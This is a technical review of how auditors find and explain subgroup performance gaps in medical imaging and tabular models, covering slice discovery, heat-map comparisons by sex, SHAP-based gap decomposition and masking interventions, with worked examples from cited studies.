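Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a version of Domino that doesn't need the correct labels. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, some with an added hospital tag, bright vertical lines or both. At the strongest setting, each artefact appeared on 80% of the sick patients' images and 20% of the others. In the test images, each artefact was equally common in sick and healthy patients. They treated the lines as known to the auditor and the tag as hidden.

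Splitting the images by both tag and lines revealed much larger performance gaps than splitting them by lines alone. The clusters largely separated the four combinations of tag and lines, and accuracy in the purest clusters matched accuracy in the true groups. The method found these groups without prior information about either artefact, whereas saliency maps and concept scores had struggled to detect unknown shortcuts. However, both artefacts were easy to see and strongly affected the networks.

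*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this check and also analyses the original X-rays, where nobody knows the true groups. It forms the clusters on one set of images and measures performance on another, so that a cluster can't score poorly just because it collected cases the model happened to get wrong. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by the records. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 clusters differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the data.

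These figures exaggerate the advantage over ordinary groups, because the method uses the classifier's predictions to form the clusters. In the worst cluster, the classifier flagged 98% of the sick patients and 98% of the healthy ones. This cluster is little more than a collection of flagged X-rays, so its accuracy of 0.61 is roughly the share that show an enlarged heart. The low accuracy is useful to know about, but it isn't comparable to a gap between men and women, because a patient's sex doesn't depend on the classifier's output.

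The researchers described each cluster by the recorded attributes that were unusually common in it. Some clusters remained unexplained, including two that had similar descriptions but differed in accuracy by 6 points. The network performed poorly on another cluster, which contained many images with pacemakers. Retraining it with extra weight on that cluster raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients) from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemaker labels. Only 200 images had these labels, so the improvement may be due to chance.

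A slice can suggest a cause for researchers to test. Olesen and colleagues looked for slices in classifiers of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and found that the best and worst slices differed in how many patients had a chest drain, the standard treatment. The classifiers gave higher scores to patients with drains, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes in the test set, the AUROC gap between men and women was no longer significant. This is evidence that drains cause much of the gap, although some gap may remain.

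*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) finds slices in a type of network that first predicts concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The method takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts that most affect the network's predictions, and groups the images by the network's scores for these concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. On four datasets with known slices, 78% to 100% of the ten best-fitting images belonged to the true slice, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same networks.

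The concepts also help separate two kinds of error. In one slice, the network mistook land birds for water birds because it misclassified them as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. In another slice, from a task of adding two digits, the network recognised both digits as 1 but gave the wrong sum. Most training images with two 1s were red and these were not, so the network had trained on few images like them. The first error calls for better recognition of size, and the second for more training images of two 1s in colours other than red.

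Konforti and colleagues included the background of the bird pictures and the colour of the digits in their lists of concepts, so the lists already contained the features that defined the hidden groups. An auditor who leaves "pacemaker" off the list can't expect the method to return a slice with that description. She would also need a network built around concepts. The researchers didn't test the method on X-rays.

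## How are attributions compared with error gaps?

An auditor who finds a performance gap between two groups can check whether the model's attributions also differ between them. Suppose a pneumonia classifier raises more false alarms for women than for men. If its heat maps for the women it wrongly flags mostly highlight areas outside the lungs, something in those areas may be causing the false alarms.

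### The procedure

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose the groups, the decision threshold, the attribution method and the region or feature of interest before looking at any results.
2. For each case, calculate the share of the attribution that falls on the region or feature.
3. Sort the cases into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and compare the groups' average shares within each type.
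4. Calculate a confidence interval for each difference.
5. Reduce the performance gap, for example by retraining the model, and measure the shares again.

For an image, the calculation in the second step is

share = heat inside the region ÷ heat in the whole image

For tabular data, it is the size of one feature's score divided by the total size of all the scores.

The choices in the first step can change the result greatly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) applied eleven attribution methods to a network that had given the wrong colour for a small block in a computer-generated scene. The block received 3% of the attribution with Grad-CAM, 58% with Integrated Gradients and 94% with plain gradients.

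Some comparisons also need a cutoff for how hot a pixel must be to count. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) studied a network that identifies blond hair in celebrity photographs, where most of the blond people are women. The heat maps overlapped the face more in photographs that went against this pattern. But they chose their cutoff, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, by looking at the maps. An auditor who does this can easily exaggerate the difference between groups without meaning to.

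The confidence intervals have to allow for repeated images of the same patient, which tend to resemble each other. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples whole patients, with all their images. It also warns that the measured gap between the best and worst groups is above zero even when the groups are equal. For example, if four equal groups each have a measured false-positive rate with a standard error of 2 points, the average gap between the highest and lowest is about 4 points. Measured gaps in attribution shares are inflated in the same way.

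Some audits report performance gaps and heat maps without connecting them. In *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish two types of heart failure. Its AUROC was 0.736 for Black patients and 0.612 for White patients. The heat maps they show centre on the heart and the blood vessels of the lungs, which is plausible, but the researchers don't compare the maps by race or type of error. The maps therefore can't help explain why the network did worse for White patients.

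### An audit of pneumonia detection

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, carried out the first four steps. They trained the same network five times with different random seeds and averaged the predictions. The test set had 1,000 X-rays, with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other cases for each sex, so differing pneumonia rates between the sexes could not distort the comparison. They used one threshold for both sexes, chosen on separate validation data.

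The classifier wrongly flagged 73 of the 250 women without pneumonia and 55 of the 250 men without it, a gap in false-positive rates of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 14.5). It found about as many real cases in women (200) as in men (205).

The researchers then outlined the lungs with separate networks, and a doctor inspected every outline. They used Grad-CAM to draw a heat map for the class that the network had predicted, and calculated the share of the heat inside the lungs:

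| X-rays | Men | Women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| True positives | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| False negatives | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| True negatives | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| False positives | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |

The share is lowest for women with false positives, the group that the performance gap is about. This would make sense if the network sometimes mistook something outside the lungs for pneumonia, and did so more often in women. However, the interval for false positives includes zero, because there were only 128 of them. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.9 points would have required about three times as many.

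A difference between the sexes among false positives would not be enough to show that heat outside the lungs accounts for the extra false alarms, because women's shares are also lower when the network is right. If such heat does account for them, the difference should be larger among false positives than among true negatives. It is 3.6 points larger, but the interval runs from roughly −5 to 12, so we can't tell from these data whether the difference really is larger among false positives.

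The overall difference of 3.9 points has a clearer interval, but it combines all four outcomes. False positives have low shares in both sexes, and women have more of them, which lowers the women's average even if nothing else differs. Weighting the outcomes by the number of cases gives 64.3% for men and 59.6% for women, slightly different from the published averages. With the same mix of outcomes as the men, the women would have averaged 60.5%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for about 0.9 of the 4.6 points between the men's and women's weighted averages.

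### Lung size can produce the difference

When a heat map is the same colour everywhere, its share inside the lungs equals the lungs' share of the image. If the lungs take up 35% of the image in men and 28% in women, the shares differ by 7 percentage points even though the map contains no information about the network.

Real heat maps are not uniform, but part of their heat may be. Let g be the fraction of the heat that is aimed at the lungs, and suppose the rest spreads evenly over the whole image. If the lungs cover a fraction a of the image,

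share = g + (1 − g) × a

With the lung areas above and g at 45% for both sexes, the share is 64.3% for men and 60.4% for women. These lung areas are invented, but they show that a network that treats men and women identically can produce almost the whole difference that Haupt and colleagues found.

Grad-CAM's coarseness adds to the problem. The layer that Haupt and colleagues used has only 8 by 8 cells, so each cell covers a square about 37 pixels wide in a 299 by 299 image. Heat from a cell at the edge of a lung spills over the outline. Smaller lungs have more edge for their area, so they lose a larger share of their heat. Haupt and colleagues mention spillover and warn against reading the in-lung share of heat as the share of the decision made inside the lungs. However, they compare the shares without adjusting for lung area.

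A simple check is to lay the men's heat maps over the women's lung outlines. If the men's average share then falls by about 4 points, the outlines account for the difference. An auditor could also solve the equation above for g and compare g instead of the share, although this assumes that the remaining heat is spread evenly.

A score that claims not to depend on size may not help. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, scale the heat map m and the region r so that each sums to 1 over the image, and then calculate

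score = Σ(m × r) ÷ Σ[(m + r)/2]²

The score is 1 if the map matches the region exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. It stays the same when the map and the region grow or shrink together. But a uniform map doesn't shrink with the lungs. If the lungs cover a fraction a of the image, its score is 4a/(1 + 3a), which is 0.68 when they cover 35% and 0.61 when they cover 28%.

A heat map can also mislead in the opposite direction because it shows only location and not, as Serianni and colleagues point out, colour, shape or texture. Breast tissue overlaps the lower lungs on a chest X-ray, so a network could respond to the brightness of the breast shadow while all the heat stayed inside the lung outline. The in-lung share would then be high even though the network was using the wrong feature.

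### Other explanations for the false alarms

Haupt and colleagues suggest that breast shadows, other soft tissue, body build or the image borders may have contributed to the gap. The breast shadow explanation has some medical basis, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that the shadow can hide or confuse signs of lung disease even for radiologists.

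Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this idea on chest X-rays from CheXpert and from NIH, the collection that Haupt and colleagues drew their images from. They cropped the lower two fifths off each X-ray, leaving the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap did not close. This result counts against breast shadows as the main cause, although cropping also removes the lower lungs and so could create differences of its own.

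Another experiment by Weng and colleagues is harder to explain by what the network has learned. For pneumothorax, large gaps between men and women appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whether the network was trained on NIH or CheXpert. The test images or their labels are therefore the likelier source. If the labels are wrong more often for one sex, even a perfectly faithful heat map won't reveal it. Weng and colleagues measured AUROC using the original NIH labels, while Haupt and colleagues had pneumonia labels from experts, so the same explanation may not apply to the false positives in Haupt and colleagues' study.

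The gap may also depend on where the shared threshold falls. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital (median gap 12 points) and 54 at the other (median gap 6 points). These gaps therefore arose mainly at the shared threshold. The same pattern appeared when the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers had random weights, so the gap doesn't require that part to have learned a shortcut.

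If a hospital closes such a gap by setting a separate threshold for each group, the network and its heat map of the evidence for pneumonia in each X-ray stay the same. The attribution shares therefore can't track the change in the gap, although the new thresholds do change which cases count as false positives.

In a similar case, Shu and colleagues averaged their image network's predictions with those of a second model, which used patients' demographic details and other illnesses. This reduced the AUROC gap between Black and White patients from 0.130 to 0.024 without requiring any change to the image network or its heat maps.

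The threshold probably doesn't fully explain the error gap in the pneumonia audit, because the AUROC was also lower for women (0.837) than for men (0.882). The interval for that difference, 0.002 to 0.091, only just excludes zero. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant AUROC difference between the sexes in only one of their datasets.

### Does the share move when the gap shrinks?

Haupt and colleagues also retrained their network to reduce the gap. They gave it equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia in every training batch. They also added a classifier that tried to identify the patient's sex from the network's internal activity, and trained the network to make this classifier fail. The test results changed as follows:

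| Out of 250 in each group | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |
| True positives | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |

The difference in false positives between women and men fell from 18 patients to 6, but mostly because the network produced eight more for men and only four fewer for women. It also found ten more cases of pneumonia in men and only one more in women, so the gap in true-positive rates grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points. Part of this may come from the threshold, which fell from 0.462 to 0.425 when the researchers chose it again after retraining.

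This was a chance to test the link between the heat maps and the errors, but the main article gives in-lung shares only for the original networks. If the difference between men's and women's shares had disappeared along with most of the false-positive gap, the case for a connection would be stronger. If the difference in shares had stayed at about 4 points, lung size would look like the better explanation.

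The researchers call the difference in heat maps "associative and hypothesis-generating", and say that finding the mechanism would require masking regions or evening out the brightness of the images. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* makes a stronger claim. It combines measures of unfairness with LIME and SHAP, and claims that this provides a "mechanistic understanding of model behaviour", but placing a gap next to a list of influential features doesn't show that the features produced the gap.

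### Cases with a known cause

Comparing several networks on the same images avoids the problem of lung size. Serianni and colleagues did this with pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, from 50% to 100%, and trained 20 networks at each level. As the background matched more often, accuracy in the worst group of test images (such as water birds on land) fell from 81% to 21%, and the score for how well the heat maps matched the birds fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

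Accuracy fell by 74% and the score by 42%, although the researchers say that the two declines mirror each other almost exactly in proportion. Both fell, so the maps did respond to the cause of the errors, but the size of the change in a heat map is a poor estimate of the size of a gap.

In *Exploring the Role of Explainability for Uncovering Bias*, Stanley, Wilms and colleagues (2023) first trained a network to identify the sex of 4,547 adolescents from real brain scans. It was significantly better at recognising White boys than Black boys, and slightly better at recognising Black girls than White girls, so it may have leaned towards predicting "female" for Black adolescents. The saliency maps differed between the groups in brain regions linked to puberty, whose timing is associated with race. Puberty is therefore a plausible cause of the performance gaps, but real scans differ in too many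 ways to confirm it.

The same research group built a simulator called SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images) to control the cause of bias. It deforms a template of an average brain, using patterns of variation from real scans, to create brain images of many simulated people. It then deforms one small region to represent a disease, and can deform another to represent a feature unrelated to the disease.

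Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, used SimBA to simulate 2,002 people, about half of them with the disease. They made three versions of the dataset. Two contained the irrelevant feature, planted in 70% of the people with the disease and 30% of the others, either close to the diseased region or on the opposite side of the brain. The third left it out. The people, their diseases and the networks' starting weights were the same in all three, so any difference in the results came from the planted feature.

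The networks found more of the sick people with the planted feature but also raised more false alarms for healthy people with it. Overall accuracy rose from 84.8% without the feature to 87.7% with the nearby one, because the feature predicted the disease equally well in the test data. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have preferred the network with the shortcut.

The researchers then tried three remedies. Reweighing gives each training image a weight that makes the planted feature and the disease statistically independent. Here, sick people with the feature get a weight of about 0.7 and sick people without it about 1.7. Unlearning trains the network to hide whether an image contains the feature, much like the method in the pneumonia audit. The third remedy trains a separate network for each group. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, after subtracting the gap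 for the dataset without the feature:

| Remedy | Nearby feature: true positives, false positives | Distant feature: true positives, false positives | Saliency in the feature's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1, 20.3 | 17.4, 11.9 | Raised |
| Reweighing | 0.4, −0.7 | −0.8, −0.3 | Similar to the dataset without the feature |
| Unlearning | 12.2, 15.5 | 4.6, 3.6 | Higher than with the other remedies |
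| Separate networks | −2.3, −1.5 | −3.1, −1.5 | Similar to the dataset without the feature |

The saliency maps therefore followed the effect of the planted feature. This is much better evidence than the difference between men and women in the pneumonia audit, because the dataset without the feature shows how much saliency the same region attracts in the same people anyway. That largely rules out anatomy as an alternative explanation.

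The separate networks' gaps look small in the table because of the subtraction, but with the nearby feature the networks found 92.7% of the sick people in one group and only 72.1% in the other. The gap was just as large without any planted feature. About 70% of one group's training images showed the disease, compared with 30% of the other's, so each network tended to predict the more common answer for its group. Saliency in the planted region correctly stayed low, because the feature wasn't causing this gap. An auditor who expected saliency to track every performance gap would have wrongly concluded that the maps had failed.

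Unlearning reduced the network's identification of the planted feature to chance level, yet a 12-point gap in true-positive rates remained for the nearby feature. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the feature and the disease may have been too similar for the network to separate. The network may also have retained the information in a form that the added classifier couldn't detect. Either way, the pneumonia network may still have used sex-related features after its own retraining, even if the added classifier could no longer identify the patient's sex.

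*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024), a follow-up with simulated brain scans, measured how much information about planted features different layers of a network contained. Containing more information about a feature did not necessarily lead the network to use it as a shortcut. Testing whether a network's internal activity reveals a patient's sex therefore can't alone show whether the network uses that information. When there were several planted features, changes in brightness influenced the network more than changes in shape.

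In the 2024 experiment, the researchers calculated the saliency scores from averaged maps of ten correctly classified images, and the scores they compared came from people who had both the disease and the planted feature. These were all true positives, so the experiment doesn't show whether maps of false positives would have revealed the feature, which an auditor investigating false alarms needs to know.

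As in other planted tests, the features were also easy for a heat map to highlight. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that SimBA can only simulate local deformations and artificial changes in brightness, while real images contain many interacting causes. The experiment used only one type of network.

The group's newer simulator, SCAR, could test the problem of anatomy directly. Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* that SimBA's deformations don't systematically change a region's volume. SCAR lets the user specify how a variable such as age affects the volume of each brain region, and achieves the intended volumes with average errors of 0.3% to 2.66%. The group has used it to test programs that infer causes from data, and the programs often reported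 connections that weren't there. To test attribution shares, a researcher could make one region smaller in half of the simulated people, keep the signs of disease the same, and measure how much the region's share of the heat map falls.

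## Can a gap be divided among the model's input features?

When a model uses a table of named features, such as age and income, an auditor can try to calculate how much of a gap comes from each feature. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which SHAP uses to explain single predictions. It divides a payoff among the features by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. The methods below differ mainly in their payoff, written v(S) for a set of features S.

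### Dividing a difference in scores

With SHAP, a person's score s is the average score c plus that person's SHAP values:

s = c + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

In 2020 Lundberg, who had introduced SHAP with Lee, applied this to groups. Averaging the equation over each group and subtracting removes c:

mean score in A − mean score in B = Σᵢ (mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B)

Each term on the right is one feature's share of the difference. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) derive an equivalent formula in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*.

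The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* divides the gap between men's and women's risk scores among a model's input features, using 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default doesn't depend on their sex. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model gives women higher risk scores, and SHAP attributes the difference to reported income, as it should. Errors in the training labels are harder to trace. Under-reporting women's defaults has no effect when none of the model's four features is correlated with sex. But if the model also receives a score for purchases of a certain brand, which is correlated with sex, it uses that score to reproduce the error in the labels. SHAP then attributes the difference to the brand score, even though that score is accurate.

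The tutorial's remedy is to add sex as an input. The brand score's share of the gap then moves to sex, while a share caused by under-reported job histories stays with job history. This separates errors in the labels from errors in the features, at least in a simulation where the true risks are known to be equal.

### What the division misses

The features' shares of a gap can cancel each other out. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + x₂, and the average values of the two features are (2, 1) in group A and (1, 2) in group B. The shares are +1 and −1, so the average scores are equal. The SHAP tutorial produces a similar case by combining the errors in job history and in the default labels. Men and women get about the same average score, but women who don't buy the brand get a worse score than they should. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) treats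 such cancellation as a reason to compare attributions as well as outcomes.

The formula also never uses the true outcomes, which is a bigger problem for anyone investigating errors. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ in group A but x₁ + x₂ − 1 in group B. The same model is exactly right for group A and always 1 too high for group B, so its mean squared error is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Because SHAP values depend only on the model and the inputs, the shares are still +1 and −1, and they can't explain the error gap.

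One apparent fix is to explain the model's yes-or-no decision and average the SHAP values over healthy patients only. The shares then sum to the gap in false-positive rates, and Begley and colleagues extend their method to error rates in this way. But an exact sum can still mislead. Imagine a classifier that flags every patient with a positive blood test. Half the patients in each group test positive, and everyone who tests negative is healthy. In group A all the positive patients are sick, but in group B only half of them are:

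| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, negative test | 50 | 50 |
| Healthy, positive test (wrongly flagged) | 0 | 25 |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 33% |

The blood test gets the whole 33-point gap because it is the only feature. But positive tests are equally common in both groups, and the classifier treats them the same way. The groups differ in how often a positive test means disease, and dividing the score among features cannot show that.

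Comparing averages also misses differences in how the scores are spread. A score is independent of group membership if its whole distribution is the same in every group. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proves that this neither implies nor follows from the independence of each feature's attribution. The score can be independent when the attributions aren't, because group differences in the attributions can cancel when they are added up. To see how each attribution can be independent when the score isn't, let the score be x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Group A contains the people whose two features match, and group B contains everyone else. Each feature is 1 for half of the people in either group, so its SHAP values have the same distribution in both. But everyone in group A scores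 0, while people in group B score 1 or −1.

A lender that approves scores above 0.5 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A. Lundberg's formula gives both features a share of zero, which is correct for the gap in average scores but doesn't explain the gap in approvals. If the auditor applies the formula to the approval decision instead of the score, each feature gets 25 of the 50 percentage points in the approval gap.

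Mougan Navarro also proves that if all the attributions taken together are independent of group membership, the score is too. He uses this result in a test that trains a classifier to guess a person's group from the full list of SHAP values. For pairs of racial groups, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.50 for a randomly assigned group. The test detects both cancellation and the matching-features case, but a high AUROC isn't proof of a fault, because a model that correctly uses age will have different attributions in two groups of different ages.

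### Dividing the errors

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, start from the errors. They divide the difference in average loss between two populations, where the loss can simply be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Their method sorts the data into baseline variables W (such as age and sex), other features Z (such as diagnoses) and the outcome Y. It starts with population A and swaps in population B's data one part at a time:

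gap = effect of swapping W + effect of swapping Z given W + effect of swapping Y given W and Z

This helps in the earlier example, where outcomes are 1 lower in group B. The model makes no errors on outcomes that follow group A's rule, whatever the features are, so the first two terms are zero and the last term equals the entire error gap.

A second step looks for the features responsible. For each type of patient, the researchers estimate how much a swap changed the loss. They then suppose that only the features in S had shifted, and check how well this reproduces the changes:

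v(S) = 1 − [average of (change from shifting S − actual change)²] ÷ [average of (actual change)²]

The Shapley value divides this payoff among the features, so each feature's share measures explained variation, not points of accuracy. If a swap raises the error rate by 20 points for half the patients and lowers it by 20 points for the rest, it adds nothing to the gap, but some features will still get large shares.

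The method needs labelled data from both populations, and the kinds of people who are common in population B can't be too rare in population A. It doesn't need a full causal graph, but it makes assumptions about what a partial shift looks like. For a shift in Z, for example, it assumes that the features in S influence the other features and not the reverse.

Feng and colleagues applied the decomposition to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for patients with heart failure, mostly because of differences in the features. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two populations, so comparing averages was little help. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital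 noted that over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

Their other case, a model that predicts who has public health insurance, comes closer to a test. The model was 84% accurate in Nebraska, where it was trained, and 66% accurate in Louisiana. The main cause was a change in how the features related to coverage, and income was the most important feature. The researchers revised the model using the top features from each explanation method. Revisions based on their own method did at least as well as those based on a rival method that used random forests.

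Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, divide gaps in familiar rates, including the true-positive and false-positive rates. Their payoff is the classifier's rate divided by that of a random classifier. They first compute a Shapley value for each group, treating the groups as the players. With two groups, the difference between these values works out to

φ_A − φ_B = v(A) − v(B)

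so this stage only rescales the gap. In the pneumonia example, the false-positive rates were 19% and 46%. If a random classifier flags half of healthy patients, the payoffs are 0.38 and 0.92, and their difference of 0.54 is the original 27 points divided by 50. The useful work happens in the next stage, which divides each group's value among the features and subtracts one group's shares from the other's. This requires a rate for the classifier with every subset of the features, so the results depend on how the auditor handles the missing ones.

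Using census income data, the researchers compared the Shapley value with four similar rules for dividing a payoff. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours put women at a disadvantage, while marital status put men at a disadvantage. Begley and colleagues, using the same dataset, found that marital status contributed heavily to the overall gap between men and women. Both calculations may be correct, because the two studies used different models and payoffs. But an auditor who read only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about marital status.

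Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, don't divide the gap at all. They shuffle a feature's values between people, or leave the feature out, then train a new model and calculate

score = gap after the change − gap before

A negative score means the gap shrank. The scores work for any measure of bias but don't have to sum to the gap. In a simulation with ten features, the two correlated with group membership got strongly negative scores, as they should. That simulation measured differences in predictions, not in errors.

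Training a new model for every feature is slow, so for larger datasets the method uses 2,000 small models, each trained on a random 20% of the people and 20% of the features. A feature's score compares the models that lack it with the whole collection. On the census data, being a husband had the most negative score. However, a small model that lacks this feature will usually also lack the other features that reveal a person's sex, so dropping only this feature from the full model could have a much smaller effect.

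### Correlated features and causal order

Correlation also affects the Shapley shares, because the payoff depends on how a method fills in the features it hasn't revealed yet. Imagine that poverty raises a marker of inflammation in the blood so regularly that the two numbers are always equal. A model's score is simply the marker, and the average scores of two groups differ by 1. There are at least three ways to divide this difference:

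| How the method fills in an unrevealed feature | Share of poverty | Share of the marker |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the revealed feature | 0 | 1 |
| From the revealed feature | ½ | ½ |
| From the revealed feature, always revealing causes first | 1 | 0 |

A hospital choosing inputs for its model needs the top row, which describes the inputs the model uses. A health department deciding where to spend money may learn more from the bottom row, which describes where the difference began.

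For auditors who can't run the model on altered inputs, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring the information about group membership that a feature shares with the decision, which it calls the feature's "potential" contribution. Poverty and the marker would have equal potential contributions here, although the model uses only the marker.

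*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) divides the gap among causal paths instead of features. The method takes a causal graph and models each feature as a function of the features before it, plus random error. It blocks a path by sending a randomly drawn group membership along it, while open paths carry the real one. A path's Shapley value is the average effect of opening it, taken over all possible orders of opening the paths.

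The test used health records from 14,704 people and a model that predicts survival over 15 years. The gap was the difference in predictions between white and non-white people. Ordinary SHAP, which uses the method in the top row of the table, attributed 3.18 points of this gap to economic status and 0.99 points to the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Revealing causes first changed these shares to 3.55 and 0.61, because economic status contributed 0.31 points through the sedimentation rate in addition to 3.24 points directly.

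The path shares depend on the graph, which nobody knows for certain on real data. Pan and colleagues took some of their graphs from earlier studies and built another with an algorithm and expert knowledge. On data about reoffending, the path shares summed to within 6% to 15% of the total gap, far closer than an existing method. This is weak evidence that the graph was right, because reversing an arrow between two features can change the individual shares without changing their total.

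### Removing a feature

Auditors often want to know a feature's share of the gap because they are considering removing the feature. The share predicts the effect of removal in one simple case, where the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, nobody retrains it, and the gap is a difference in average scores. Giving everyone the same value for the feature then removes exactly its share. Even in this case, removing a feature can create a gap where there was none. In the model x₁ + x₂ above, x₁ has a share of +1 and x₂ has a share of −1, so removing x₁ leaves a gap of −1.

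The prediction fails if features interact. In the earlier model x₁ × x₂, each input gets half the credit for the output, measured from a baseline of (0, 0), but setting either one to 0 removes the whole output. The same happens with a gap between groups if both features are 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B.

Retraining causes the opposite problem, because other features can replace the one whose influence is reduced. Begley and colleagues retrained a model that predicts income, with a penalty on the influence of sex. The share of the gap attributed to sex correctly fell to zero, since the model's output no longer depended on sex. But the difference in predictions between men and women fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The shares attributed to marital status and relationship had grown. A developer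 who reported only the share for sex could make the model look much fairer than it was. The total of all the shares is harder to manipulate, because it must still equal the gap.

The same problem limits some advice from Amri-Jouidel and colleagues. They point out that if income raises the approval rate of both sexes but raises men's more, reducing its role will narrow the gap by making both sexes worse off. They suggest a policymaker might prefer to reduce the role of a feature that helps men and harms women. This is a sensible way to choose which feature to try first, but after the model is retrained, a correlated feature could undo the effect on either group.

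Sometimes a feature should be corrected rather than removed. In the simulation where women's incomes are under-reported, accurate figures would improve the model's predictions and narrow the gap between the sexes. But if women really did earn less, the features' shares of the gap could be exactly the same, and there would be no error to correct.

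## How can one show that a feature causes the gap?

A feature's calculated share of a gap can differ from how much the gap would change if the feature changed. An auditor can test this directly with an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, the model or the training data. The auditor changes the feature, keeps everything else the same and measures the gap again.

The conclusion a researcher can draw depends on where she intervenes. Editing the input shows how a trained model responds to the feature. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the feature shows whether the model uses that information. Retraining on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label shows whether the correlation in the original data leads to the gap.

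### Editing the input

Suppose the auditor masks every scanner's marker and runs the same pneumonia classifier on the same patients. If the classifier then handles the X-rays that had markers the same way as the others, the false-positive rates fall from 19% in group A and 46% in group B to 10% in both, and the 27-point gap disappears. Each X-ray and its edited copy form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the factor under test. Differences in age or illness between the groups therefore can't explain the change.

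Masking could also remove only part of the gap. If the classifier still flags 25% of the healthy patients whose markers she masked, the rates are 11.5% and 16%. Masking has then removed 22.5 points of the gap, and the other 4.5 must come from something else about these patients or their X-rays, such as the scanner's contrast.

The auditor should look at both rates as well as the gap, because pasting the marker onto every X-ray would also close the gap, by raising both rates to 100%. She also needs a control, such as masking a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image, in case the classifier reacts to the mask itself.

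An experiment by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, shows how much the control matters. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on data where sex strongly predicted the diagnosis. To find regions linked to sex, they compared each network's heat maps with those of two other networks, one that recognises sex and one trained on balanced data. They then masked an eighth of each image. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of four groups: men and women, with and without an effusion.

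| Network | Gap before masking | Change after masking suspected regions | Change after masking random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 41.4 points | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Vision transformer | 36.9 points | −7.3 | +23.2 |

Masking random regions narrowed the ResNet's gap almost as much as masking the suspected ones, so the 5.9-point reduction is weak evidence that the suspected regions caused the gap. For the vision transformer, random masks widened the gap by 23.2 points. Achara and colleagues warn that masked images can differ too much from the training data for the result to be conclusive.

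Some features are also hard to mask without hiding the disease. Chest drains, which influenced the pneumothorax classifiers of Olesen and colleagues, can lie across the lung, so masking a drain could also hide the edge of a collapsed lung.

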